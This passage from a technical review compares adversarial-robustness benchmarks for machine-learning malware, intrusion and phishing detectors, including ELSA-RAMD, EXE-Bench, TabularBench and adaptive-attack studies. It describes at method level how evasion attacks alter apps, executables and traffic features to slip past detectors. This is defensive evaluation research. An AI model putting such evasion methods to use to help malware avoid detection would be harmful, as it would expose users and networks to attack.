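In Track 1, each app is a vector of 1,461,078 binary values, one for each DREBIN feature. The attack searches for a list of features to add or remove, starting with features found in benign apps. Some kinds of feature can only be added. The attack runs with limits of 25, 50 and 100 changed features, and the detector that still flags the most malware at 100 wins. ELSA describes the attacker as knowing the model itself, but the attack uses only the features and the detector's scores. An attack that also used gradients might help more malware evade detection within the same limits.

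In Track 2, the attack injects components from benign apps or obfuscates existing ones. Before the search starts, a tool tries each change on a copy of the app and discards any that causes an error. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues say this makes all the altered apps functional. However, Scano and colleagues found that apps can build and install without errors and still crash at start-up, and changes that work separately may fail in combination. The attack's limit is also unclear, because ELSA describes it as a cap on the amount of injected data, while Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues give it as 100 changed features.

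Track 3 uses the F1 score, which combines the share of malware that a detector flags with the share of flagged apps that are malware. The final result summarises the F1 scores on four successive test sets. ELSA reports 12,500 apps per half-year, and Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues report 25,000 apps per test set, covering 2020, 2020–2021, 2021 and 2021–2022. These descriptions agree if each set covers a year and shares half its apps with the next, in which case the four scores are not independent.

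### Results and the winner

The table gives the share of all 1,250 malicious apps that each detector flagged, and the drift score from Track 3.

| Detector | No attack | 25 features changed | 50 features changed | 100 features changed | Apps edited (Track 2) | Drift score (Track 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 43.3% | 33.8% | 19.9% | 77.7%, unofficial | 0.78 |
| SecSVM | 75.4% | 15.0% | 10.6% | 5.4% | 11.7% | 0.77 |
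| SVM-CB | 75.4% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 0.76 |
| C-PCT | 59.6% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 35.8% | 0.62 |
| DREBIN | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.79 |

SVM-CB limits the weight of features whose usefulness changes over time. C-PCT is a neural network trained on new data with a method meant to preserve its earlier correct answers. pralab's *Android Malware Detectors* supplied DREBIN and SecSVM as baselines. Organisers of the competition had helped develop SecSVM, SVM-CB and C-PCT, so the results cover a narrow range of research groups.

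DeepTrust's lead in Track 1 is far too large to be due to chance. With 100 changes, it flagged 249 malicious apps, compared with 68 for SecSVM and none for DREBIN. Still, it had flagged 979 before the attack, so it lost about three-quarters of its detections.

The best detector depends on the track. DREBIN came last under both attacks but first on drift. C-PCT flagged almost nothing in Track 1 at 100 changes but had the best official result in Track 2. DeepTrust did much better than C-PCT in Track 2, but its developers ran that test outside the competition.

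All five detectors flagged more malware in Track 2 than in Track 1 with 100 changes, which is expected if feature-space attacks are a worst case. The difference is very large for DeepTrust. The Track 2 attack removed only eight of DeepTrust's 979 detections but 919 of DREBIN's 966, so the attack is not weak in general. Either DeepTrust is very robust to real edits or its scores were a poor guide for the attack's search.

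### How DeepTrust misleads a search

DeepTrust consists mainly of two neural networks, A and B, both trained on adversarial examples. A is the more heavily trained of the two. If A gives an app a score of at least 0.78, DeepTrust flags the app and returns A's score. Otherwise it checks B's score, and if that is at least 0.5, it flags the app and returns B's score. If B's score is below 0.5, an auxiliary model determines whether to accept it or go back to A's score with a threshold of 0.5.

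Suppose A gives an app 0.80 and B gives it 0.90, and DeepTrust returns 0.80. The attack then finds a change that lowers A's score to 0.75 and leaves B's unchanged. This is progress, but DeepTrust now returns B's score, 0.90, so a search that keeps the candidates with the lowest scores would probably discard the change.

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues intended this effect, and it is useful against an attacker who can only follow the scores. An attacker who could see both networks might lower both networks' scores together. The competition used one kind of search, so its results can't show how DeepTrust would perform against such an attacker. The team also tuned the adversarial training using feature-space attacks with the same limits as the competition's.

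Network A on its own detected 47.0% of the malware with 25 changes, 26.6% with 50 and 12.4% with 100. DeepTrust did slightly worse with 25 changes but clearly better with 50 and 100. Network A also wrongly flagged 85 of the 5,000 benign apps, while DeepTrust flagged 49, one fewer than the rules allow. Much of the robustness therefore seems to come from adversarial training, with switching between networks adding to it when the attack can make many changes.

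A separate experiment gives weaker evidence for the switching. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues combined an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one. Detection of malware with 25 changes rose from 31.4% for the robust network alone to 40.1% for the combination, but false alarms also rose, from 53 to 83. Averaging the two networks' scores instead gave 21.3% detection and 26 false alarms. Some of these differences may come from how readily each system flags an app. The result for a combination with another robust network is more convincing, because detection of malware with 50 changes rose from 17.6% to 21.1% while false alarms fell from 78 to 60.

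### No sign of a second round

ELSA planned to run the benchmark in "periodical evaluation rounds", with newer apps each time. But in March 2026, the competition's website still showed only the April 2025 deadline. SaTML's *Competitions* lists four contests for its 2026 conference, and none concerns malware detection. Without newer apps, the drift track still tests detectors on data from 2020 to 2022.

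*McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) gives Android researchers a newer shared dataset, a large collection with several kinds of features for each app. It focuses on drift. Detectors became less accurate over time, and models that used different kinds of features agreed less often.

### EXE-Bench

Ponte and colleagues published EXE-Bench in July 2026. Its 30 detectors all trained on the same Windows programs, about 600,000 of the files recovered from the EMBER dataset. The detectors cover six basic designs. One, EMBER GBDT, applies decision trees to features designed by experts, and the other five are neural networks that work from a file's raw bytes. The remaining 24 detectors are variants of four of those networks, six for each, designed so that their verdicts can come with a proof of resistance to small changes.

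Each detector gets four scores between 0 and 1, and the overall score is their average. The performance score is the F1 score on the test set. The temporal score is the average F1 on programs from ten later periods, weighted by the number of programs in each. The periods run from January 2019 to April 2022, but the last four months supply 43% of the programs and so have a large influence on the result. The speed score is

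I = e^(−t)

where t is the average number of seconds per file on an ordinary processor. The fourth score measures robustness.

For the robustness tests, Ponte and colleagues selected 5,000 programs that were not packed (compressed or encrypted in a way that hides their contents). Excluding packed programs reduces the risk that an attack will damage a file. The selected programs come from the same period as the training data, so the detectors should perform best on them.

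The benchmark uses three kinds of attack. FullDOS overwrites a part of the file header that modern Windows barely uses. Content-shift adds up to 4,096 bytes between the headers and the program's main contents. GAMMA adds sections from benign programs, with no penalty for size. GAMMA has seven settings, which differ in the number of added sections and where they come from, so there are nine attack settings in all. Each attack uses a genetic algorithm and at most 500 queries per program.

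EXE-Bench runs its attacks through maltorch, a public Python library. An earlier library, *secml-malware* (Demetrio and Biggio, 2021), provides white-box and black-box attacks on Windows malware detectors. Such libraries make attacks much easier to repeat, but users still choose the settings. EXE-Bench sets these as well, which brings it closer to an attack suite like AutoAttack.

### Detection rate and the area under its curve

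EXE-Bench measures the size of a change by its Levenshtein distance in bytes. The robustness score is based on a curve that shows the detection rate at each perturbation budget ε. As printed, the formula is

DR(ε) = (adversarial files that are detected and have d ≤ ε) ÷ (all adversarial files)

where d is the distance between an altered file and its original. The robustness score R is the area under this curve, divided by the largest distance in the benchmark, ε_max, to keep it between 0 and 1.

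The printed formula is flawed because its denominator includes every adversarial file, even those that exceed the budget, so the detection rate can only rise as the budget grows. An invented example with 100 adversarial files shows the effect.

| Budget | Files within budget | Of these, detected | Rate as printed | Rate among files within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 KB | 40 | 30 | 30% | 75% |
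| 1 MB | 70 | 45 | 45% | 64% |
| 5 MB | 100 | 51 | 51% | 51% |

The last column behaves as a robustness curve should, at least in this example, because detection falls as the attacker makes larger changes.

The printed formula would also stop a perfect detector from scoring 1. A detected file adds to the area only from its own distance d up to ε_max, so the score would be

R = average of [1 − d ÷ ε_max], counting undetected files as 0

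If the changes averaged 1 MB and the largest was 5 MB, a detector that caught every file would score 0.80. Ponte and colleagues describe 1 as the score of a robust detector and say that the curve shows how robustness degrades, so they probably meant something closer to the last column. It isn't clear from the paper which version produced the published scores, so a score of 0.80 doesn't necessarily mean that the detector caught 80% of altered malware.

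Adding an attack that makes larger changes would increase ε_max, which could rescale every detector's score even if none of the detectors had changed.

### What the robustness scores show

The table gives the results for the six basic detectors and one of the variants.

| Detector | Performance | Temporal | Robustness | Speed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER GBDT | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
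| BBDnn | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| NGramConv | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| ResNet18 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| BBDnn-RsDel | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| AvastStyleConv | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.45 |

Accuracy on ordinary test data is a poor guide to robustness here. MalConv and EMBER GBDT have the same performance score, but their robustness scores are 0.18 and 0.80. ResNet18, which converts each program to an image, does well on ordinary files but fails even against the two attacks that make small changes.

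BBDnn may score highly because it reads only the first 100 KB of a file, whereas MalConv reads about 2 MB. GAMMA can add megabytes of benign material, but much of it may fall outside the part that BBDnn reads. Ponte and colleagues suggest this explanation, and their curves are consistent with it, since BBDnn overtakes EMBER GBDT only after the attacks have added a few megabytes.

The variants support this explanation too. BBDnn's six variants have robustness scores between 0.45 and 0.62, while no other neural network or variant scores above 0.19. BBDnn differs from the other networks in more than its input length, so this isn't proof. Retraining MalConv on the first 100 KB, or adding the benign material within BBDnn's input, would be a better test. If the short input is the reason, BBDnn's resistance to these attacks is real but may disappear when an attacker changes where the new material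 goes.

EMBER GBDT's robustness score of 0.80 seems to contradict Demetrio and colleagues' original tests, in which GAMMA left the same kind of detector, one based on decision trees, flagging only 14% of the malware. The training data, threshold and benign material differ, but the way EXE-Bench counts may matter more.

Unlike AutoAttack, EXE-Bench averages over adversarial files, so an attack that fails offsets one that succeeds. It also tests each detector on files prepared against other detectors. Ponte and colleagues attacked six detectors directly. If the score pooled an equal number of files from each of those attacks, only a sixth of the files would have been designed to evade EMBER GBDT. EMBER GBDT could miss all of those, catch all the others and still have a detection rate of 83%. The leaderboard doesn't separate direct attacks from transfers, so readers can't tell how close this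 example is to the actual results.

Low scores are easier to interpret. The same averaging would have raised the scores of MalConv and ResNet18, so their low scores mean that many files evaded them even though most had been prepared against other targets.

### Detectors that faced only transfer attacks

The 24 certifiable variants faced no direct attacks because these would have taken too long. BBDnn-RsDel, for example, classifies 100 altered copies of each file and takes a majority vote. Judging by its speed score, this takes about three seconds per file. Testing 5,000 programs under nine attack settings, with 500 queries per program in each setting, would require 22.5 million queries. That would take about two years at this speed, though a graphics card would be faster.

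Leaving out direct attacks should make the variants look more robust than they are. Even so, all six variants of BBDnn and all six variants of MalConv scored below their originals, and direct attacks would probably widen those gaps. For the other two networks, most of the variants scored higher than the original, but the missing attacks could explain the improvement.

The false positive rates complicate both comparisons. Ponte and colleagues set the other detectors' thresholds to flag 1% of benign files but left the variants' voting rules unchanged, since changing them might invalidate the proofs. A variant may therefore detect more or less malware only because it flags files more or less readily. The robustness score, unlike the F1 score, does not account for false positives.

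EXE-Bench also has no detectors trained on adversarial examples, the approach used for DeepTrust and most of the best models on RobustBench. Ponte and colleagues found such training too slow. The fastest published method had needed 5.7 days for three passes through fewer than half as many programs as EXE-Bench uses. They also left out the MAB-Malware attack, saying it is known to corrupt files, although Song and colleagues had reported that 96% of the files they altered with rebuilt changes kept their behaviour. Both omissions limit how far the ranking applies to Windows detectors in general.

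### How the weighting affects the ranking

The overall score weights its four parts equally. Without the speed score, BBDnn-RsDel would rise from 22nd place to fourth. EMBER GBDT would stay first, followed by BBDnn and its six variants. Speed is therefore the main reason these variants are scattered through the published ranking.

The unit of time also affects the ranking. With t in seconds, a detector that takes three seconds per file scores 0.05 for speed. If the formula divided t by ten, the same detector would score 0.74, and BBDnn-RsDel would come sixth or seventh overall. Ponte and colleagues also tried 1 ÷ (1 + t) and found no meaningful change, but it too penalises a detector heavily for taking a few seconds.

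The top ranking also depends on how the scores are weighted. EMBER GBDT beats BBDnn on everything except speed, but BBDnn would come first if speed counted for slightly more than 30% of the total and the other three scores shared the rest equally. Speed matters more for a scanner that checks every file as it opens than for one that examines a few suspicious attachments. The benchmark's website lets users choose their own weights, which is more useful than a single ranking.

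### What the two benchmarks fix

| Condition | ELSA-RAMD, attack tracks | EXE-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 75,000 apps from 2017–2019 | About 600,000 programs from 2017 or earlier |
| Samples attacked | 1,250 apps from 2020–2022 | 5,000 unpacked programs from 2017 or earlier |
| False positive rate | At most 1% | 1%, except for certifiable variants |
| Attacker's information | Scores, plus the features in Track 1 | Scores, or another detector's scores |
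| Permitted changes | Adding, removing or obfuscating app features | Overwriting part of the header or adding content |
| Size of change | Set limits | A curve over all sizes |
| Search | Genetic | Genetic, at most 500 queries |
| Check that samples work | Each change must apply without errors (Track 2) | Relies on the design of the changes |
| Who runs the attacks | Entrants | The benchmark's developers |
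| Main robustness result | Share of malware still detected after 100 changes | Area under the detection curve |

Both benchmarks let readers compare detectors on the same samples, which wasn't possible with the separate studies of AdvDroidZero. ELSA-RAMD's main result is easy to interpret because it is the share of all the malware that a detector still flags. EXE-Bench shows more about how robustness changes with the amount of altered material, but its final score combines too many things to translate into a detection rate.

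The two sets of results can't be compared, so DREBIN's 0% and EMBER GBDT's 0.80 do not show that Windows detectors are more robust than Android ones. DREBIN was tested on newer malware with an attack aimed directly at its features, and its result is the detection rate after the largest permitted change. EMBER GBDT was tested on malware from its training period, and its result is an average over small and large changes and probably over direct and transferred attacks.

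Neither benchmark runs the altered samples to check that they still work. This matters more for ELSA-RAMD's Track 2, where the attack can combine many edits to an app's components, than for EXE-Bench, where most of the added material never runs.

Both benchmarks also rely only on genetic search, whereas AutoAttack combines several kinds of attack. A malware detector whose scores mislead a genetic algorithm could rank highly on either benchmark without being much harder to evade by other means. Adding an attack that uses only labels, and a gradient attack for detectors that allow one, would test for this with the same data and permitted modifications.

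## Partial standards for intrusion and phishing detectors

Many intrusion and phishing detectors take rows of numbers as input, such as the statistics of a network flow or the properties of a web address. Researchers can publish such rows without distributing malware, so both fields have plenty of shared datasets. They have fewer shared attacks and hardly any shared evaluation protocols.

A shared dataset gives groups the same samples to test on, but each group may alter them differently. A shared attack fixes the permitted changes and the search method, though groups may run it on different data. A shared protocol fixes the remaining choices, including which samples to attack, how many false positives to allow and what counts as a success. AutoAttack is a shared attack, while RobustBench provides a shared dataset, attack and protocol.

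### TabularBench and the Constrained Adaptive Attack

TabularBench (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) is the closest benchmark to RobustBench for tabular data. It tested more than 200 models built on five neural network designs, and its public leaderboard is open to new models. Three of its five datasets come from security, and the other two concern credit and survival in intensive care.

| Security dataset | Samples | Features | Constraints |
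|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic (CTU) | 198,128 | 756 | 360 |
| Phishing addresses (URL) | 11,430 | 63 | 14 |
| Windows malware | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 |

The benchmark uses the attack that the same team introduced in *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (CAA; Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024). CAA accepts rules about which features the attacker can change, each feature's range and type, and how features relate to each other. In the botnet data, the attacker can change 432 features but can't reduce the number of connections. In the phishing data, a hostname can't be longer than the whole address, and an address that contains "http" must also contain a slash.

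A gradient search needs a measure of how badly a record breaks a rule, not just whether it does. CAA therefore turns each rule into a penalty that is zero when the record obeys the rule. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the CAA paper, lists the translations from rules to penalties.

| Rule | Penalty |
|---|---|
| a is at most b | max(0, a − b) |
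| a equals b | Size of the difference between a and b |
| a is one of several allowed values | Distance to the nearest allowed value |
| Two rules must both hold | Sum of their penalties |
| At least one of two rules must hold | The smaller of their penalties |

The search then looks for a record x that maximises

classification error on x − sum of the penalties for x

If a step gives a phishing address a 30-character hostname but a total length of 26, the penalty is 4, which pushes the next step towards a shorter hostname or a longer address. When a rule sets one feature equal to an expression, CAA also recalculates that feature after every step. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' traffic example, it would overwrite the number of bytes with the product of the other two features.

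Like AutoAttack's versions of PGD, the gradient search halves its step size when progress slows. It runs once from the original record and once from a random point nearby, in case the first run leads into a region where every record is invalid. If both runs fail, CAA switches to MOEVA, an older genetic search that looks for changes that cause an error, stay small and satisfy the rules.

CAA saves time by running the faster gradient search before MOEVA. Against one phishing model, it took 17 seconds, while MOEVA alone took 75. The two searches also find different weaknesses. Across four datasets, the gradient search succeeded on 477 samples that MOEVA missed, and MOEVA on 953 that the gradient search missed. On the botnet data, the gradient search never succeeded against any of the five models, so using it alone would have made all five appear perfectly robust.

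### How far to trust the TabularBench scores

The table shows the share of malicious samples that each model still detected under CAA, without any synthetic training data.

| Model | Phishing, ordinary training | Phishing, adversarial training | Botnet, ordinary training | Botnet, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 8.9% | 56.7% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| RLN | 10.8% | 56.2% | 94.1% | 97.1% |
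| VIME | 49.5% | 69.8% | 40.8% | 94.0% |
| STG | 58.0% | 90.0% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| TabNet | 11.0% | 91.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

Before the attack, the ordinary phishing models all detected between 92% and 95% of the phishing addresses, so their accuracy didn't reveal these differences. TabularBench counts an attack as a failure if CAA produces a record that breaks a rule, so impossible records can't inflate the success rate.

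Some of the high scores depend on a small search budget. MOEVA runs for 100 generations by default. When Simonetto and colleagues doubled that for the botnet data, RLN's score under ordinary training fell from 94% to below 40%, and with 1,000 generations it fell to zero. The scores of TabTransformer and STG stayed high, so these models are far harder to evade than RLN, even though all three score similarly at the default setting.

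The perturbation budget raises a similar doubt about the malware results, where no model lost more than two percentage points to the attack. The budget lets CAA move a record by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5. Many of the malware features record whether a program imports a certain function. If the benchmark codes these as 0 and 1, adding a single import moves the record by 1, twice the budget. The attack would then be unable to make one of the simplest changes in malware evasion, and the near-perfect scores would be weak evidence of robustness. The phishing scores also depend on the budget. The adversarially trained TabNet, the best phishing model in the table, detected nothing when the budget rose to 5.

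The main results also leave out the false positive rate. The scores cover only malicious samples, so a model can improve them by flagging more of everything. Adversarial training raised TabNet's detection of unaltered phishing from 93.4% to 99.5%, but it may have become better at recognising phishing or just more likely to flag any address. On the botnet data, TabNet detected 0.2% of botnets after the same training, even without an attack. Setting every model to the same false positive rate, as EXE-Bench does for most of its detectors, would make the models much easier to compare.

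CAA also works only on feature vectors. Simonetto and colleagues defend this by citing Dyrmishi and colleagues, who suggested constrained feature-space attacks as an alternative that takes less computation than attacks on real objects. In that study, however, the examples that took less computation were a good substitute for botnet traffic but not for Windows malware. The 2023 paper also tested ten levels of attacker knowledge, from full access to the model and its rules down to no access to either. TabularBench relies on one attack, whose gradient step requires access to the model's internals.

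### TabAttackBench

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with a similar name, does not enforce domain constraints, and the researchers leave dependencies between features to future work. It runs five white-box attacks from image research on four models and eleven datasets, none of them from security. The attacks include PGD and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one large step instead of PGD's many small ones.

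They instead measure how conspicuous the changes are, for example by counting altered features and checking whether the new record is a statistical outlier. In an income dataset, nearly every record that the FGSM and PGD attacks produced was an outlier. These measures are useful, but a record can look statistically normal and still be impossible. For example, a network flow whose byte count is slightly wrong for its packet count would pass the outlier check.

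TabAttackBench also shows the risk of applying one setting throughout a suite. A larger perturbation budget includes every smaller change, so the best possible attack can't get worse as the budget grows. Yet against one model, the success rate of an iterative attack fell from 100% to about 40% on a physics dataset when the budget increased. Testing a range of budgets revealed the fault, which TabAttackBench traced to steps that had become too large. The drop disappeared when the attack used smaller steps and more of them.

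### An early benchmark for network intrusion

*An Adversarial Robustness Benchmark for Enterprise Network Intrusion Detection* (2024) tried to create common test conditions for detectors built from decision trees, which TabularBench does not include. It runs A2PM, the attack that makes random changes within learned limits, for at most 15 rounds. The data come from the popular CICIDS2017 collection of recorded attacks, a corrected version of it, and HIKARI, which contains newer traffic.

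Without adversarial training, the detectors missed almost every altered flow. The only exception was a detector that caught 15% on HIKARI. The next table gives the share of altered malicious flows they caught after adversarial training.

| Detector | CICIDS2017 | Corrected CICIDS2017 | HIKARI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 74.1% | 99.1% | 69.5% |
| XGBoost | 76.5% | 99.6% | 44.7% |
| LightGBM | 73.1% | 86.1% | 15.6% |
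| Explainable Boosting Machine | 60.1% | 95.0% | 46.1% |

Correcting the dataset raised the scores by 13 to 35 points with the same attack and the same kinds of detector. Results from two papers that use CICIDS2017 may therefore not be comparable. The gain from adversarial training may be specific to A2PM, because the benchmark used a simple form of A2PM to create the training examples.

Some of the benchmark's conclusions are too favourable. On the original CICIDS2017, the share of unaltered attacks that the detectors caught fell by 11 to 14 percentage points after adversarial training, although the benchmark reports no harm to performance on regular traffic. False alarms also fell, so the training seems partly to have made the detectors less likely to flag traffic of either kind. On HIKARI, the published figures for XGBoost under attack fit seven malicious flows among twelve flagged, out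 of about 4,000 malicious flows in the test. The benchmark interprets XGBoost's 58% precision as a sign that the model detected more than half of the altered flows, but precision is the share of flagged flows that are malicious.

Some of the altered flows probably could not exist as real traffic. Six of the 24 features describe the timing and rate of the server's packets, which an attacker can influence only indirectly, and the benchmark doesn't list any feature as fixed.

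### Four verdicts on random forests

Three studies from 2026 show that little has been settled since. Each compares several kinds of detector under one set of conditions but uses its own selection of attacks. All three include a random forest, a detector that takes a vote among many decision trees.

*Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Raj, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) used the FGSM and PGD attacks on traffic from internet-connected devices. *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) ran eight attacks from a public library against a neural network, then tested the resulting adversarial examples on fourteen other detectors. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) again used the corrected CICIDS2017 data, with attacks that include a search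 designed for decision trees.

| Study | Attack on the random forest | Before | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise benchmark, corrected data | A2PM, aimed at the forest | 99.9% detected | 0.01% detected |
| Raj and colleagues | Transfer from a neural network | 99.98% accuracy | About 27% accuracy |
| Alatawi | Transfer from a neural network | 97% detected | About 29% detected |
| Zaro, corrected data | Searches aimed at the forest | 100% detected | 99.7% detected |

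The 29% follows from Alatawi's detection rates and sample counts. None of these random forests had adversarial training. Raj and colleagues conclude that random forests collapse under slight changes and recommend a convolutional neural network. But in Zaro's tests, the forest was among the most robust detectors and the convolutional network was the weakest.

The features Raj and colleagues used may explain much of their result. Their detectors read each flow's identifier, ports and timestamp, which Zaro removes because they can reveal which flows are attacks. A forest can learn that every flow in a time window belonged to an attack. The smallest change in the test is 0.01 standard deviations per feature. If the timestamps had a standard deviation of one day, that change would move a flow by about 14 minutes, possibly out of the window. The forest would then fail because it had memorised the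 recording schedule, which has nothing to do with recognising intrusions.

The measure also differs. Raj and colleagues altered the whole test set, including benign flows, and measured accuracy over twelve classes, so mistaking a port scan for a ping sweep counts as an error even though a security team would still get an alarm. Their "convolutional" network is a stack of fully connected layers, so the recommendation also refers to a different design from Zaro's.

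The contrast between the enterprise benchmark and Zaro is harder to dismiss, because both used corrected CICIDS2017 flows. The benchmark's forest used only 24 timing features, and the attacker could apparently change all of them. Zaro's used 82, of which the attacker could change 42. The server's replies, connection flags and protocol fields stayed fixed, so the forest could still rely on them. Zaro's main budget also allowed a typical feature to roughly double at most, while A2PM can make repeated changes anywhere within the range it has learned. Either difference could explain most of the gap, and neither study tests them separately.

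### Could the altered flows be real traffic?

Zaro's attack comes nearest to something an intruder could do, although it changes flow statistics rather than packets. After each change, it rounds features that must be whole numbers, keeps values within the range of the training data and restores the order of minimum, mean and maximum. Zaro also checks how often the changes break the arithmetic relationships between features, and repeats the experiment with those relationships enforced. For the tree-based detectors, an exact search of the permitted changes confirmed the scores, which largely removes the worry that a better search would have succeeded where the attack failed.

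Alatawi states that the study measures robustness at the level of features and does not show that anyone could produce the packets. A classifier trained to recognise which of the eight attacks had altered a record was right 97% of the time, and it identified PGD and FGSM almost perfectly. The attacks evidently leave strong traces, a sign of how artificial the records are. Alatawi's best defence, trained on examples from the same eight attacks, reduced their average success rate to 3%, but it may have learned to spot these traces, which an intruder who slowed down a real attack would not leave.

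The attack success rate before the defence is also unclear, since the paper gives both 41% and 56%. Its other figures support 56%. The average detector caught 87% of 230,879 unaltered attacks, but only 67% of a set that combined these with 205,224 altered ones. It must therefore have caught about 44% of the altered attacks and missed the other 56%.

Raj and colleagues concede that some of their changes may not correspond to any real flow, but they argue that an attacker could plausibly make changes this small. The argument is reasonable for packet timing but makes no sense for a flow identifier that the researchers had converted to an arbitrary number.

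### New attacks and altered old ones

Zaro had planned to use altered attacks as a substitute for attacks that a detector has never seen, and included unseen attacks only as a check. The check showed that altered attacks were not a good substitute. For this check, Zaro removed one family of attacks at a time, such as botnets or port scans, from the training data and tested the detectors on that family, with each threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%.

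| Detector | Known attacks, altered | Unseen families |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 25.8% |
| FT-Transformer | About 95% | 22.8% |

XGBoost matched the random forest on altered attacks but detected barely half as many unseen attacks. Even a perfect attack suite would not have revealed this difference, because its attacks are altered versions of known malicious samples.

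The same limit applies to phishing. Most of the hard cases that Apruzzese and colleagues obtained from a security company were unlike anything in the detector's training data. A phishing email that a language model writes from scratch is also a new sample, not an altered one. The detection rate on such emails is useful, but it doesn't measure evasion and belongs in a separate column from attack success rates.

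### Reused edits and priced changes in phishing

SpacePhish is the closest thing to a shared attack on phishing-page detectors. *Raze to the Ground* built on SpacePhish's page edits, but its attack also queries the detector, so the two papers' results aren't directly comparable.

The edits also suit only detectors that read a page's code or address. Some phishing detectors compare a page's appearance with the pages of well-known brands, and an invisible link doesn't change a screenshot. Such a detector would get an excellent score in a SpacePhish test because the attack wouldn't change its input. A fair test would edit logos and layout, and check that victims still recognised the brand.

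TabularBench's phishing data have a different problem: some features are much harder to change than others. A phisher can freely choose the length of the address, but changing the site's page rank takes far more effort. Unless the benchmark holds page rank fixed, a Euclidean limit treats equal changes to the two features as equivalent. The March 2026 study that assigns a cost to each feature change addresses this. Those costs are a matter of judgement, but the study states them, so a group that disagrees can substitute its own and rerun the analysis, whereas a distance limit of 0.5 leaves the assumptions about effort unstated.

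### What each project shares

| Project | What others can reuse | What still varies or is missing |
|---|---|---|
| TabularBench | Data, attack and most of the protocol | A fixed false positive rate |
| TabAttackBench | Data, attacks and most of the protocol | Domain constraints and security data |
| Enterprise benchmark | Public data and an attack | Fixed features and a common false positive rate |
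| Raj and colleagues | Public data and standard attack formulas | Choice of features, settings and scoring |
| Alatawi | Public data and library attacks | Traffic rules and attacks aimed at each detector |
| Zaro | Public data, code and a detailed protocol | Use by other groups |
| SpacePhish | Page edits | Query budget and search method |
| Priced phishing changes | A way to charge for changes | Agreement on the prices |

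Sharing an attack without a protocol achieves little. The studies that used A2PM, for instance, stopped it after different numbers of rounds.

A protocol is also the easiest of the three to share, since it requires no malicious files or attack code. Zaro's list of 42 changeable features could apply to many other studies, because popular intrusion datasets describe flows with similar statistics. Running A2PM on Zaro's random forest, with and without that list, would show how much of the difference between 0.01% and 99.7% comes from the features the attacker can't change.

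## Fixed attack suites and attacks designed for one defence

A fixed attack suite lets readers compare detectors because every detector faces the same attacks. But developers know those attacks in advance and can fit a detector to them, sometimes without meaning to, by adjusting it until its score stops rising. An adaptive attack, designed after studying a particular defence, is harder to prepare for. It also differs from one defence to the next, so a low success rate may mean only that the attacker had less skill or gave up sooner.

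The best argument for a fixed suite is that it finds weaknesses in so many defences. Croce and Hein used the same AutoAttack settings on every image model they tested, and nearly all the models scored lower than their published results. A suite also doesn't rely on developers to attack their own work well, which they have little incentive to do.

### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

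*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) argues for adaptive attacks by breaking 13 defences from leading machine learning conferences. Almost all the original papers had included an adaptive attack, whereas hardly any defence papers did in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still reduced the accuracy of every defence substantially below the published figure, in most cases to that of an undefended model.

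The new attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the ones in the original defence papers. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Some had also set the attack to maximise the wrong quantity, so even a perfect search could end with an input that the model still classified correctly.

One of the 13 defences, k-Winners Take All, keeps the k largest outputs of each layer in a neural network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can change which outputs are kept, so the predictions change abruptly and the gradient doesn't indicate the effect of a larger step. A gradient attack can therefore fail even when adversarial examples exist nearby. For functions that are hard to differentiate, Tramèr and colleagues recommend trying other search methods, including ones that use only scores or labels.

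"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concludes that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences it examined. However, these defences were chosen to illustrate different ideas, so a common attack was less likely to work on them than on a random sample. The attacks also had several features in common, such as a simpler quantity to maximise and a choice of search methods. A benchmark could at least include a checklist of these features, even if the attacks cannot be automated.

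### An Android defence with two detectors

PAD-SMA, an Android defence, shows what a fixed suite can miss. It combines a malware detector with a second detector that looks for signs of adversarial changes. If the first accepts an app but the second finds it suspicious, PAD-SMA can flag the app as malicious. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* tests PAD-SMA and seven other models with σ-binary, a white-box attack on feature vectors of zeros and ones. In simplified form, σ-binary searches for a vector with a low value of

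malware score + C × suspicion score + share of features changed

The first score comes from the malware detector, and the second, the suspicion score, comes from the detector of adversarial changes. C is the weight of the suspicion score in the search, and the attack tries several values of C. An oblivious attack leaves out the suspicion score.

The table compares the two kinds of attack on the five defences that have a second detector. The last column gives the share of benign apps that each defence flags when there is no attack.

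| Defence | ASR, oblivious | ASR, adaptive | ASR, adaptive, at most 10 features changed | Benign apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNN | 97.9% | 100% | 94.8% | 10.6% |
| DLA | 94.2% | 100% | 91.2% | 4.3% |
| KDE | 91.8% | 100% | 93.1% | 5.5% |
| DNN+ | 61.4% | 100% | 97.5% | 6.2% |
| PAD-SMA | 3.3% | 94.6% | 36.3% | 10.4% |

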